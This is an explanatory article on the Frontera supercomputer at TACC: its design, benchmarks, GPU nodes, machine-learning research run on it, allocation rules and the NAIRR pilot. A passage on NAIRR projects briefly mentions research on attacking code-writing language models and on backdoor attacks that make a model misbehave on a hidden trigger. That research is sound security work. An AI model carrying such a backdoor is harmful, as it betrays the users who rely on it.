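# Frontera, the NSF supercomputer in Texas: its use for AI and its successor Horizon

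## What Frontera is and why the NSF built it

Frontera is a retired supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), a research centre of the University of Texas at Austin. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, paid for it. Academic scientists across the country used it from June 2019 to October 2026, mostly to simulate things such as hurricanes, merging neutron stars, and the behaviour of molecules and new materials. When it opened, it was the fastest computer at any university and the fifth fastest in the world. It was built almost entirely from ordinary processors, but it also had a small set of graphics processors that some researchers used for machine learning. Its successor, Horizon, which opened to early users in November 2026, has far more hardware for AI.

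TACC was founded in 2001. Its first supercomputer ran at 50 gigaflops, or 50 billion arithmetic operations a second, which TACC says is a fraction of a smartphone's speed today. Larger machines followed with NSF support, and three of them debuted in the world's top ten: Ranger in 2008, Stampede in 2012 and Stampede2 in 2017. More than 125,000 researchers and students have used the centre's systems, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026).

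In August 2018 the NSF awarded TACC $60 million to buy and install Frontera. The university's announcement in UT News, *New Texas Supercomputer to Push the Frontiers of Science*, listed the main suppliers: Dell EMC for the servers, Intel for the processors, Mellanox for the network and DataDirect Networks for the storage. The name, Spanish for "frontier", alludes to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by Vannevar Bush that led to the founding of the NSF. Early users gained access in June 2019, and full production began that September.

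According to TACC's *About Frontera*, Frontera replaced Blue Waters, a University of Illinois machine then close to retirement, as the NSF's leadership-class system. A leadership-class system is the largest machine a funding agency runs for open science, reserved mainly for problems too big for its other machines. NSF (2019) required researchers applying to use Frontera to show that they needed a computer of its scale.

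A supercomputer is a large set of servers wired together so that they can work on one problem together. Each server is a node, with its own processors and memory, and a job may use one node or thousands. In *Frontera User’s Meeting Welcome and Intro*, TACC's executive director, Dan Stanzione (2021), told users that Frontera was not much bigger than Stampede2 and took up less floor space, but that TACC had designed it for the largest problems and tried to run it that way. On its Texascale Days, the centre let single teams run on 4,000 or 8,000 nodes at once. Eleven teams had asked for a place in the early 2021 session.

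Frontera is a leadership-class system, able to take on the biggest problems, but most of its jobs must have been small. By January 2021 it had delivered 80 million node-hours (a node-hour is one node in use for one hour) over about 2.46 million jobs, an average of about 33 node-hours per job. Large runs may well have taken most of the time, since a single hour on the whole machine uses as much as nearly 250 average jobs.

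### Precision, peak speed and HPL

Published figures for Frontera's speed range from 23.5 to 40 petaflops. All are correct, but they differ in the length of the numbers used in the calculations and in whether the speed was measured by running a program or is theoretical. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A petaflops is 10^15 of these per second, and an exaflops is 10^18.

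Computers store decimals in a fixed number of bits. Double precision uses 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits; single precision uses 32 bits and gives about seven; half precision uses 16 bits and gives about three. Simulations often need double precision because they repeat a calculation over many steps and rounding errors accumulate. Training a neural network requires much less precision, and AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need less circuitry to multiply, so a chip designed for them can do many more operations per second.

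Frontera's peak speed, calculated from its specification, was 38.75 petaflops at launch, which TACC rounds to 39 or 40. The calculation multiplies its 448,448 processor cores by 2.7 billion cycles a second and 32 double-precision operations per cycle. Real programs run slower because cores spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other nodes. Xeon processors of this generation also lower their clock speed when they run their widest arithmetic instructions, so the peak figure overstates their speed even when they aren't waiting for data.

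The lower figure is Frontera's score on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which a machine solves a huge system of linear equations in double precision. TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by this score. TOP500's *Texas Advanced Computing Center/Univ. of Texas* lists Frontera at 23.516 petaflops, 61% of its peak. The system Frontera solved had 9,262,848 equations in as many unknowns, according to the list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026). Solving n equations this way takes about (2/3)n³ operations, here 5.3 × 10^20, or a little over six hours at 23.5 petaflops. The coefficients alone fill close to 690 terabytes, just under half of the nodes' combined memory.

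Both figures are double-precision speeds, and neither is much of a guide to AI performance. In *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, Yarbrough (2026) reports, for example, that Horizon reaches 132 petaflops on HPL, but 20 exaflops at 16 bits and 80 exaflops at 4 bits. Part of the gap arises because the last two figures are peak specifications and the HPL figure is a test result, but most of it comes from the difference in precision.

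### Nodes, network and power

Frontera's main system started with 8,008 nodes, each with 192 gigabytes of memory and two 28-core Intel Xeon Platinum 8280 processors. TACC added 396 more nodes in January 2021, but the official speeds never included them. TACC's *Frontera User Guide*, last updated in 2026, lists 8,368 nodes in 101 racks.

A simulation spread over thousands of nodes has to exchange results constantly, so the network matters nearly as much as the processors. In a simulation of the atmosphere, for example, a node working on one patch needs data from the edges of the neighbouring patches. Frontera used InfiniBand, a fast, low-delay link common in supercomputers. Every node had a connection of 100 gigabits per second to a switch in its rack, and links of 200 gigabits per second joined those switches to six central ones. Each rack switch served 44 nodes, which together could send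 it 4,400 gigabits per second, while its 18 links to the central switches carried 3,600. If all 44 nodes sent data beyond their rack switch at once, each would get about 82% of its full rate. That reduction is small for a large network, and few programs would notice it.

TACC installed about 50 petabytes of disk storage, mostly "scratch" space for the working files of running jobs, and 3 petabytes of faster flash memory for the jobs that read and wrote the most data. Water piped to the racks cooled the main system, and some of the graphics processors sat in tanks of mineral oil. The whole installation drew almost 6 megawatts at its peak. In 2021, Stanzione estimated that about 30% of the power came from solar and wind.

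### Why TACC chose ordinary processors

Frontera's main system had no graphics processing units (GPUs), which gave the world's two fastest machines in 2019, Summit and Sierra at US Department of Energy laboratories, most of their speed. A GPU is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. It does far more arithmetic per watt than an ordinary processor, but only for programs reorganized to suit it. In November 2019 Frontera was the fastest machine on the TOP500 without such accelerators, according to a TACC release in HPCwire, *TACC Announces Results of Top500 List* (2019).

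TACC chose this design to suit the software that scientists already had. Much of it had been developed over decades on clusters of ordinary processors, and a research group with a working climate or chemistry code often has neither the money nor the staff to rewrite it. In the user guide, TACC argues that a Xeon with a high clock rate performs well in the programming model that most science applications use, and that people coming from Blue Waters would find familiar tools. Stanzione told users that Frontera had been the fastest machine in the world for some problems because of its general-purpose design and the attention to ease of programming.

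He also argued from price, saying that Frontera was the only machine in the top ten to cost under $100 million. That is true of the $60 million purchase, but by November 2019 the NSF's awards for the machine, including money to run it, came to $120 million. His other example, the Japanese machine Fugaku, still cost far more, at over $1 billion. It took first place in 2020 and, as Stanzione noted, also used only ordinary processors. He described Fugaku as having followed Frontera in this. Fugaku did come later, but Frontera probably had little influence on the choice, since Fugaku's designers had settled on their own processor well before Frontera opened.

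The choice made Frontera less suited to AI work, and peak speeds at different precisions give a rough measure of how much. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers doubles the peak speed of its Xeons, to about 77 petaflops for the whole machine. There is no further gain at 16 bits, because this generation of Xeon has no 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. It does have 8-bit integer instructions, which Intel markets as Deep Learning Boost, but these mainly help with running networks that are already trained. On Horizon's GPUs, switching from 64 to 16 bits multiplies the peak speed by more than 140.

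Newer machines without GPUs have a milder form of this problem. One is LineShine, the Chinese system that has led the TOP500 since June 2026. It reaches about 80% of its peak on HPL, a much higher share than Frontera does. But on a variant of the test that allows lower precision, it is only 3.6 times as fast, because it lacks hardware to speed up low-precision arithmetic, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A machine without GPUs can therefore be the best in the world at double-precision arithmetic and still be a poor choice for training neural networks.

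Frontera also uses far more electricity than a comparable machine with GPUs. Roihu-G, a new Finnish machine with NVIDIA GPUs, is one place below Frontera on the June 2026 list, with practically the same HPL score, 23.50 petaflops. It drew 0.38 megawatts during the test, about a fifteenth of Frontera's peak consumption. Some of that difference is due to Frontera's age. Teton, a 2025 machine at Idaho National Laboratory with only ordinary processors, scored 20.8 petaflops on 1.56 megawatts, which makes it more than three times as efficient as Frontera. Roihu-G is four to five times as efficient as Teton. The ratios are rough, because the Frontera figure covers the whole installation at its busiest, but on these numbers the type of chip matters at least as much as the seven-year age gap.

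### From fifth place to retirement

Frontera entered the TOP500 in fifth place in June 2019 and kept that place in November. It was eighth in June 2020, tenth in June 2021, 21st in June 2023 and 52nd in November 2024. In June 2026, on the last list published while it was still running, it was 90th. Its score stayed at 23.5 petaflops throughout, and it fell only because others built faster systems.

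Frontera was busy from the start. In January 2021 Stanzione reported that it had been up more than 96% of the time and that its main system and both sets of GPUs were in use for 80% or more of their hours. From March to August 2020, TACC diverted about 30% of Frontera's time to emergency COVID-19 research, using roughly 10 million node-hours that other projects had been counting on. To make up for part of this loss, TACC added 396 nodes in 2021 with help from the NSF and Dell. Running around the clock, they supply about 3.5 million node-hours a year, so they needed about three years to replace the lost time.

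The NSF had planned for Frontera to run for at least five years, and it ran for seven. The storage was the first part to show its age. In November 2025 TACC told users that one of the three scratch file systems had persistent problems and was causing frequent shutdowns. The centre made it read-only, scheduled its removal for 3 December, and asked users to immediately move only the files they needed to the other two, because copying from the failing system was slow.

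TACC moved Frontera's closing date more than once. It first expected to switch the machine off around 31 May 2026, according to its *Allocations* page. Stanzione then extended the run to 30 September on a "best effort" basis in a letter to users, TACC's *The Future of Frontera and Horizon* (2026). He warned that TACC could no longer get replacements for certain parts, and that a bad enough failure might end the run sooner. The last day for submitting jobs was eventually 15 October 2026, according to a notice in TACC's *User Updates* that gave users four months to retrieve their files.

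Frontera no longer runs. It handled over 8 million jobs in its lifetime, according to TACC's *Frontera* page. The page doesn't give a total for node-hours, but if Frontera kept up the pace of its first year and a half, it would have delivered roughly 400 million in seven years. TACC plans to reuse the racks.

Frontera's closure has left a gap for the users its Xeons were meant to serve. Horizon opened with only its GPUs, and its CPUs are due in early 2027, somewhat later than the "late fall" Stanzione gave in his letter. Until then, he has directed people whose codes need CPUs to TACC's Vista, Stampede3 and Lonestar6 systems.

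## Machine learning on Frontera: the GPU nodes and what they were used for

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. The training program feeds the network a batch of examples, calculates how much each weight (an adjustable number that helps determine the output) contributed to the errors, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this thousands of times or more. The work needs chips with fast low-precision arithmetic and enough memory of their own for the weights and intermediate results. It also needs fast links between chips, because chips that share the work have to combine their results at every step. Frontera had two sets of GPUs for this, the RTX nodes and a subsystem called Longhorn. Their arithmetic was fast for 2019, but they had too little memory for the largest models, and the RTX nodes also had slow links.

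### The RTX nodes and Longhorn

The 90 oil-cooled RTX nodes each had four NVIDIA Quadro RTX 5000 cards. NVIDIA sold the Quadro line mainly to designers and engineers, but the RTX 5000 also has tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices at half precision. NVIDIA (2018) gives the card's peak speed as 11.2 teraflops in single precision and 89.2 in half precision, so all 360 cards together peak at about 4 petaflops in single precision and 32 in half precision. The 90 nodes' peak speed for AI was therefore over 40% of that of the whole main system, whose Xeons peak at about 77 petaflops in single precision. The cards lacked fast double-precision arithmetic for simulations.

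Each card had 16 GB of memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight. It stores the weight and its gradient at 16 bits each, plus three 32-bit numbers for the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. With this method, a card could hold at most a billion weights, and fewer in practice because intermediate results also take up memory. That was enough for BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which has up to 340 million weights.

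The links between the cards were the weakest part. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a bridge can join at most two of these cards, at up to 50 GB per second. Otherwise they communicate over PCI Express 3.0, at about 16 GB per second in each direction. TACC connected the nodes with FDR InfiniBand, which is two generations older than the main system's network. The four cards in each node had to share a connection of 56 gigabits (7 GB) per second.

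Longhorn, which TACC built with IBM, used the V100, then NVIDIA's main data-centre chip. The V100's peak is about 125 teraflops in half precision and 7 in double precision, so it suited both AI and simulation. Stanzione told users that Longhorn had the same design as the Sierra supercomputer. Most of its V100s also had only 16 GB of memory, but their links were much better. *Performance Analysis of Deep Learning Workloads on Leading-edge Systems* (2019), which compares several machines, reports that each GPU in this type of IBM server has a bandwidth of 75 GB per second in each direction to a neighbouring GPU, and the same to the processor. Longhorn scored 2.29 petaflops on HPL, according to TOP500, nearly a tenth of the main system's score with about an eightieth as many nodes.

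Published counts of Longhorn's nodes differ. NVIDIA's launch announcement gave it 448 GPUs, or 112 nodes at four GPUs each. *Convolutional Neural Network Training with Distributed K-FAC* (Pauloski, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also gives 112. But TACC's *Longhorn* page lists 108 nodes, including four for logins and management, which leaves 104 nodes and 416 GPUs for computing. The TOP500 entry supports the lower figure. It lists 37,440 cores, and each node has 360, counting its 40 processor cores and the 80 processing units on each GPU, so the test ran on 104 nodes. The four nodes missing from TACC's list may have been spares, or TACC may have changed its plans.

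Longhorn was at first open only to Frontera users. In 2021, University of Texas funding opened it to other researchers in the state, according to TACC (2022). TACC shut Longhorn down on 30 November 2022, leaving the RTX cards as Frontera's only GPUs for almost four years.

### How long GPT-3 would have taken

At 30% of their peak speed, the RTX nodes would need 377 days to train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or roughly 3.14 × 10^23 in all. The 360 cards have a combined half-precision peak of 3.2 × 10^16 operations per second, so at 30% of that peak they would need 3.26 × 10^7 seconds.

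At 16 bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 2.8 terabytes during training, and the 360 GPUs have 5.76 terabytes of memory between them. One copy would fit if the program spread it over all the GPUs, leaving about 8 GB on each for everything else. But each GPU would then hold only a small fraction of the weights and would have to fetch the rest from the others as it worked through the neural network.

The older network would make this slow. At 16 bits each, the weights come to 350 GB, and a node needs 50 seconds to receive them. Every training step requires at least three transfers of that size: one while the network processes the batch, one while the program works backwards to find the gradients, and one to combine the gradients. The arithmetic for one of GPT-3's batches of 3.2 million tokens would take about 350 seconds at 30% of peak. If the cards couldn't calculate during the 150 seconds of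 transfers, utilization would fall to 21% and training would take a year and a half.

The cards' small memory could slow training further. Each card's share of a batch is just over four sequences of 2,048 tokens, and with only 8 GB free, it might have to process them one at a time and fetch the weights again for each. Four rounds of transfers would take 600 seconds per step, and training would take nearly three years. Engineers could reduce the traffic by assigning each node fixed layers and sending only intermediate results between nodes, but some cards would then sit idle. Two years is probably a better guess than one, and nobody else could have used the cards during that time.

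### Lonestar6 and Vista

TACC's newer machines took over the larger AI jobs. The *Lonestar6 User Guide* lists 84 nodes with three A100s each. The A100 is the generation after the V100, and each of these has 40 GB of memory. Four more nodes have two H100s each. The guide lists the H100's half-precision peak as 1,513 teraflops, but that figure applies only to networks in which half the weights are zero in a set pattern. The ordinary peak is half as high. Lonestar6 serves only the University of Texas System and three partner universities in the state, so it couldn't replace Longhorn for Frontera users elsewhere.

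The NSF funded Vista as a supplement to the Frontera award, and TACC offered time on it through the Frontera project and the NAIRR pilot, a national programme of free computing for AI research. Vista entered full production in September 2024. According to The Next Platform (2024), it had 600 nodes with NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines a GPU and an Arm processor, and 256 nodes with processors only. Each Grace Hopper GPU has 96 GB of fast memory, can also use the processor's 120 GB, and doesn't share its network link with other GPUs, according to TACC's *Vista* page. Adam Klivans, a computer scientist at the university, said in TACC's *Vista* (2024) that his team had trained extremely large networks on it during the early-user period, at speeds well beyond those of TACC's other advanced systems.

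The last column of the table repeats the simple GPT-3 calculation for each machine, assuming 30% utilization and no memory or network delays.

| GPUs | Memory per GPU | Half-precision peak, all GPUs | Network speed per GPU | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontera RTX: 360 RTX 5000 | 16 GB | 32 petaflops | 14 Gb/s | 377 days |
| Longhorn: 416 V100 | 16 GB | 52 petaflops | 25 Gb/s | 233 days |
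| Lonestar6: 252 A100 | 40 GB | 79 petaflops | 67 Gb/s | 154 days |
| Vista: 600 Grace Hopper | 96 GB | 594 petaflops | 400 Gb/s | 20 days |

Vista's real advantage is larger than the last column suggests, since the missing delays would be longest on the RTX nodes.

### Experiments with training methods

Frontera was better suited to research on how to train neural networks, which often needs many chips for only a few hours. Pauloski and colleagues, most of them at TACC, used up to 256 of Longhorn's V100s to test a training method that needs fewer passes over the data.

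The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), finds the direction in which the error rises fastest, called the gradient, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The gradient doesn't show how quickly the slope changes, so a step may be too long for some weights and too short for others. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of this curvature, gives a better step. But that matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so for ResNet-50, the image-recognition network in the main experiment, it would have over 600 trillion entries.

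K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes the calculation affordable. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's part of the matrix by combining two much smaller ones: A, which comes from the layer's inputs, and G, which comes from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact part has 10^12 entries, while A and G have 10^6 each. The combination is a Kronecker product, whose inverse is simply the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so the program only has to invert the small matrices. With the layer's weights W and gradient ∇L written as matrices, the update is

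W ← W − α (G + γI)⁻¹ ∇L (A + γI)⁻¹

Here α is the step size, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Without the two inverses, the formula is ordinary SGD.

Pauloski and colleagues spread the extra work over many GPUs. Each GPU processes part of the batch, and the GPUs average their gradients and their versions of A and G. To make the inverses easy to apply, each GPU then computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of some of these matrices and shares the results. The curvature changes slowly, so on 64 GPUs the program repeated this computation only every 500 steps.

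Pauloski and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.3 million ImageNet images, with a target accuracy of 75.9%. On 16 GPUs, K-FAC reached the target in its 43rd pass over the data and SGD in its 76th. Each pass takes longer with K-FAC, so the projected time savings were smaller, at 18 to 25% on 16 to 256 GPUs. The team timed ten passes and calculated the total for 55 passes with K-FAC and 90 with SGD. These run lengths don't favour K-FAC, because they give it 61% as many passes as SGD, and it needed only 57% as many to reach the target.

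The advantage shrank with larger networks. For ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers, K-FAC saved 5 to 8% of the time on up to 128 GPUs and was 11% slower than SGD on 256. Some layers have much bigger matrices than others, so GPUs with small ones finished early and waited. Going from 16 to 64 GPUs sped up the fastest GPU's share of this work by six to eight times, but the slowest GPU's share by less than two times. The team also ran everything in single precision, so it didn't use the V100's fast half-precision units. Those would speed up SGD but probably not the matrix decompositions, so K-FAC might save less time in half precision.

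Other tests of K-FAC gave mixed results. *Inefficiency of K-FAC for Large Batch Size Training* (2019) found that K-FAC used very large batches no better than SGD did and had more settings to tune. *Scalable K-FAC Training for Deep Neural Networks with Distributed Preconditioning* (2022) found that two versions of K-FAC scored higher on BERT than Adam, a common optimizer for language models, after the same number of steps.

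In *HyPar-Flow* (2019), Awan, Jain and colleagues at Ohio State University used Frontera's Xeon nodes instead of GPUs because the nodes had more memory. They trained ResNet-1001, a network with 1,001 layers. Training it on a single 224-by-224-pixel image takes 16.8 GB, slightly more than a 16 GB GPU has. A 720-by-720-pixel image takes 153 GB, which still fits in a Frontera node's 192 GB.

The HyPar-Flow software divides a neural network into 56 parts, one for each core in a node. Each core passes images to the next one at a time, because most cores would be idle if they had to wait for the one before to finish the node's whole batch of 128. Each node has its own copy of the network, and the nodes average their gradients after each batch. On 512 nodes, with 28,672 cores, HyPar-Flow processed images 481 times as fast as on one node, 94% of the ideal speedup.

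This is a good result for Frontera's network, but it doesn't show that the Xeons were fast at training. The team described ordinary training on its Intel and AMD test machines as very slow, and slow arithmetic makes communication delays easier to hide. On 128 nodes of Stampede2, the software processed 940 images a second, or about seven per node. Awan and colleagues checked accuracy only at small scale, where the divided networks were as accurate as undivided ones. On 512 nodes the combined batch was 65,536 images, and batches that large can make a network less accurate unless researchers adjust the training carefully.

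### AI combined with simulation

Other projects used AI to speed up or extend simulations, and for these Frontera's processors were more useful than its GPUs. One was a search for COVID-19 drugs. *IMPECCABLE* (2020) describes a pipeline built around docking, which calculates how well a compound fits into a protein. A neural network learns to predict docking scores from a compound's chemical formula alone, and more computationally demanding simulations estimate how strongly the best candidates bind. In January 2021 Stanzione showed users figures from the computer scientist Shantenu Jha, apparently for the same pipeline. Frontera docked about 20 million compounds an hour, and the software could use more than 100,000 of its cores. The stage in which AI guided molecular simulations ran on 120 GPUs of the Summit supercomputer.

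Docking a billion compounds at Frontera's rate would take about 50 hours. In *Protein-Ligand Docking Surrogate Models* (2021), a neural network screened more than a billion within hours on supercomputer GPU nodes, so only the top scorers needed docking. But the network may discard a good compound before docking can test it.

In cosmology, researchers used AI to add detail to simulations that take little computing time. Li, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *AI-assisted super-resolution cosmological simulations*, started with a coarse simulation of dark matter and had a neural network replace each particle with 512. They trained it against a second network that learned to distinguish its output from real high-resolution simulations, and needed only 16 pairs of coarse and detailed simulations. The number of dark matter clumps of each mass came within about 10% of the detailed simulations. The network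 then filled a volume 1,000 times larger with 134 billion particles in about 16 hours on a single GPU. The fine detail is only one plausible version of what a full simulation would produce, so it is good enough for statistics about the universe but not for predicting a particular clump.

The team has since extended the method in *AI-assisted super-resolution cosmological simulations V* (Zhang, Lachance and colleagues, 2026), training one model to work across universes with different amounts of matter and other basic properties. The model increases the number of particles only eightfold, and for most masses its clump counts are within 15% of those in the detailed simulations.

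It is hard to tell how much of the work in this series was done on Frontera. *AI-assisted super-resolution cosmological simulations II* (2021) and *AI-assisted super-resolution cosmological simulations IV* (2024) both credit the Frontera project, but the results in *IV* came from machines in Pittsburgh and at Purdue University. Frontera may have contributed mainly by running the simulations used to train the networks, since these used MP-Gadget, a code for clusters of ordinary processors. *An AI super-resolution field emulator for cosmological hydrodynamics* (July 2025), which applies the approach to the hydrogen gas between galaxies, still credits Frontera.

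## Who gets time on the machine: allocations and the NAIRR pilot

Frontera was free for researchers to use, but they had to compete for time on it by applying for an allocation, which usually lasted a year. From 2024, people doing AI research could also apply through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which offers time on many public machines and access to services donated by companies.

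### Applying for an allocation

Any US researcher doing open research could apply, and TACC expected them to publish the results in a widely available journal or conference. The applicant was usually a professor or research scientist at a university, who could then add students and colleagues. Federal researchers, schoolteachers and museums were also eligible, as were companies that made their results public.

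Full proposals were limited to ten pages. Applicants had to show how fast their code ran and how much it sped up on more nodes, and use those measurements to calculate the hours they needed. TACC gave out startup allocations of up to 5,000 node-hours, or 100 on GPU nodes, for these tests. Applicants also had to list the other computers they could use. According to TACC's guidelines, the main reason for reduced or refused allocations is poor justification of the hours requested.

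A board of academic researchers reviewed the proposals. If a project's grant had already passed scientific review, the board did not judge the science again, but it still checked the methods and the computing plan. TACC's staff then decided whether the project would work on Frontera and whether there was time for it, and the NSF gave final approval. Researchers with the best proposals got close to the amount of time they requested, while TACC heavily cut lower-ranked requests.

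TACC divided time on Frontera into four tracks. Leadership allocations were for teams ready to run at large scale, and Pathways allocations were for teams still adapting their code. Community partnerships served large collaborations, such as those analysing data from a major scientific instrument, and could last three years. TACC itself awarded the discretionary time, for urgent needs, industry projects and university use.

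| Track | Share of time | Node-hours per year | GPU node-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | at least 65% | 250,000 to 5 million | up to 200,000 |
| Pathways | up to 15% | 10,000 to 250,000 | up to 12,000 |
| Community partnerships | up to 15% | 25,000 to 1 million | up to 30,000 |
| Discretionary | 5% | case by case | case by case |

TACC charged one service unit (SU) for an hour on an ordinary node and three for an hour on a four-GPU RTX node. It charged for the whole node even if a job left some GPUs idle. The RTX rate was good value for AI work. For three times the SUs, a user got nearly five times the peak single-precision speed, and about 37 times if the program could use half precision on the GPUs.

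The largest Pathways award of GPU time was 12,000 node-hours, which equals 48,000 GPU-hours and counted as 36,000 SUs. That is enough to run five or six GPUs all year. At 30% of peak speed, they would do about 1.5% of the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3. A leadership award could be much larger, up to 200,000 node-hours, or about a quarter of what all 90 RTX nodes could supply in a year.

### Requests and awards

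TACC granted a much smaller share of the GPU time requested than of the processor time. In January 2021 Stanzione showed users the totals for 113 requests from 69 organizations. TACC had awarded 63.6 million of the 111.9 million SUs requested on ordinary nodes, or 57%, but only 0.92 million of the 4.37 million requested on GPUs, or 21%. Pathways projects got 33% of the GPU time they requested, and community partnerships got 12%. The GPU figures combine the RTX nodes and Longhorn.

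The 21% figure may exaggerate the shortage of hardware. If TACC already charged 3 SUs an hour, the RTX nodes alone could supply about 2.4 million SUs a year, more than twice what it awarded on both GPU systems combined. The processor awards, by contrast, came to about 90% of the main system's yearly capacity. Some GPU requests may have been weak, since every highly recommended project got at least 90% of the time it requested. But both GPU systems were busy, so other work, perhaps including the emergency COVID-19 research, probably took much of the remaining time.

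Few of the large awards were for AI. One TACC list of them has 54 projects, mostly simulations of stars, fluids, materials and molecules. Only three titles include the terms machine learning, deep learning or neural networks, and those projects were about brain tumours, chemical reactions and thawing Arctic permafrost. The super-resolution work in cosmology was a fourth AI project. Smaller awards also supported AI. According to a TACC (2022) fact sheet, the chemist Eric Jonas of the University of Chicago asked for processor time to generate data and GPU time to develop models that work out the structure of molecules from magnetic resonance measurements.

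TACC stopped taking new applications before Frontera closed. It ended the Pathways and community tracks with the period starting in September 2025, because it could not guarantee a full year of service on the ageing machine or be sure of funding for its successor. It later closed the leadership track too.

### The NAIRR pilot

The pilot grew out of a 2020 law that required the NSF and the White House science office to lead a task force on a national AI research infrastructure. In its January 2023 report, the task force suggested starting with a pilot. That October, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI gave the NSF 90 days to launch one, according to Bates, in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot began on 24 January 2024, and TACC's Frontera and Lonestar6 were among the first machines it offered.

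In May 2024 the pilot announced its first 35 projects. Eight used Department of Energy systems and 27 used NSF systems, including Frontera, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). NCSA reported that most of the 27 went to Delta, the GPU machine it operates in Illinois, so at most 13 didn't use Delta. Frontera therefore probably had a small part in the first round, though the announcements don't give the number of projects on it or their hours.

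The subjects included the safety and security of language models, privacy, agricultural pests and medical imaging. In one security project, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette looked for new ways to attack language models that write code. A team at the University of Utah got 20,000 hours on Delta to test methods of compressing language models without damaging what they have learned. Later projects included work at the University of Washington on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger.

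In *The NAIRR Pilot* (2024), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated the combined speed of the pilot's first machines at 3.77 exaflops in half precision (16-bit), equal to about 5,000 H100s. Summit supplied 87.5% of this and was due to close that October. CSET attributed 4.5%, or about 170 petaflops, to Frontera, apparently because it assumed a 16-bit speedup that the machine's Xeons don't have. The Xeons and RTX cards together peak at about 109 petaflops, or 3% of the total.

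By January 2026 the RTX cards were among the weakest GPUs in the pilot's catalogue. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the 360 cards alongside about 1,360 H100-class chips, 608 of them in Vista. In half precision, the RTX cards' combined peak speed is about 2% of the H100-class chips'. Summit was no longer in the catalogue, and the pilot's public machines probably had a lower total peak speed than two years earlier, although the newer chips are much easier to use for AI.

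Applying to the pilot takes less work than applying for a large Frontera allocation. The project must involve AI, the users must work in the US, and the results must be open. Researchers can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time. At least two reviewers read each proposal in a roughly monthly round, and a committee with members from every provider then matches approved projects to machines or services. Applicants hear back within three months, and approved projects have a year to use what they get. People who first need to test their code can apply for a three-month startup project and get an answer within two weeks.

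A proposal still has to justify the hours it requests. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives an example of an excellent one. The team had measured that one training run of its model took 500 hours on an A100 GPU. It planned 200 runs and requested 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to do half of them on A100s. Judging by peak speeds, the same work would take about 175,000 GPU-hours on Frontera's RTX cards, more than three times the Pathways ceiling.

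The pilot had made more than 150 awards by late 2024, and NSF reported over 800 research projects in September 2026. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). A new operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with TACC, will run the pilot's website, support users and coordinate the providers. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF is paying $35 million for this over five years.

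### Do shared machines make new research possible?

Supporters of programmes like these argue that shared public machines let academics do AI research they otherwise could not. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some worthwhile AI research needs more computing than a university group can afford.
2. A shared machine can supply that computing more cheaply than the alternatives.
3. Reviewers give the time to good projects that lack other means.
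4. The awards are large enough for the research.

There is good evidence that academics need computing for AI. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, found that more than half of all requests to ACCESS, the NSF's main programme for sharing its supercomputers, involved AI methods. The share of the world's AI supercomputing held by governments and universities has also shrunk, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Even so, ACCESS had room for more projects in a late 2024 round, after awarding more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects and giving the average project 90% of its request. A group with a strong proposal could get a good deal of GPU time, though not necessarily on the newest chips.

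TACC's best evidence that it costs less than commercial cloud services is how heavily people use its machines. In *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, Stanzione (2026) described use across the centre as "effectively 100%" all year and estimated that replacing TACC with commercial cloud services would cost $400 million to $500 million a year. TACC's research spending was over $100 million in 2025, and he expected it to pass $200 million in 2026, while the centre was building Horizon. High use matters to this comparison because cloud customers pay only for the hours they use. If TACC's machines were idle half the time, the equivalent cloud bill would halve, but TACC's own costs would hardly change.

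The estimate covers all of TACC, not just Frontera. It comes to 6 or 7 cents for each of the roughly 7 billion core-hours TACC delivers a year, and a customer that large could probably negotiate a discount. TACC had over a million processor cores but only about 1,000 GPUs, so the estimate mostly reflects ordinary computing. It is good evidence for owning machines like Frontera, but weaker evidence about the cost of training neural networks.

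Heavy use also causes long waits, which Stanzione called his users' top complaint. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of time the server is busy. At 80% use the wait is 4 job lengths, and at 95% it is 19. Waits on a supercomputer are shorter because it can run many jobs at once, but they also rise steeply as the machine fills up.

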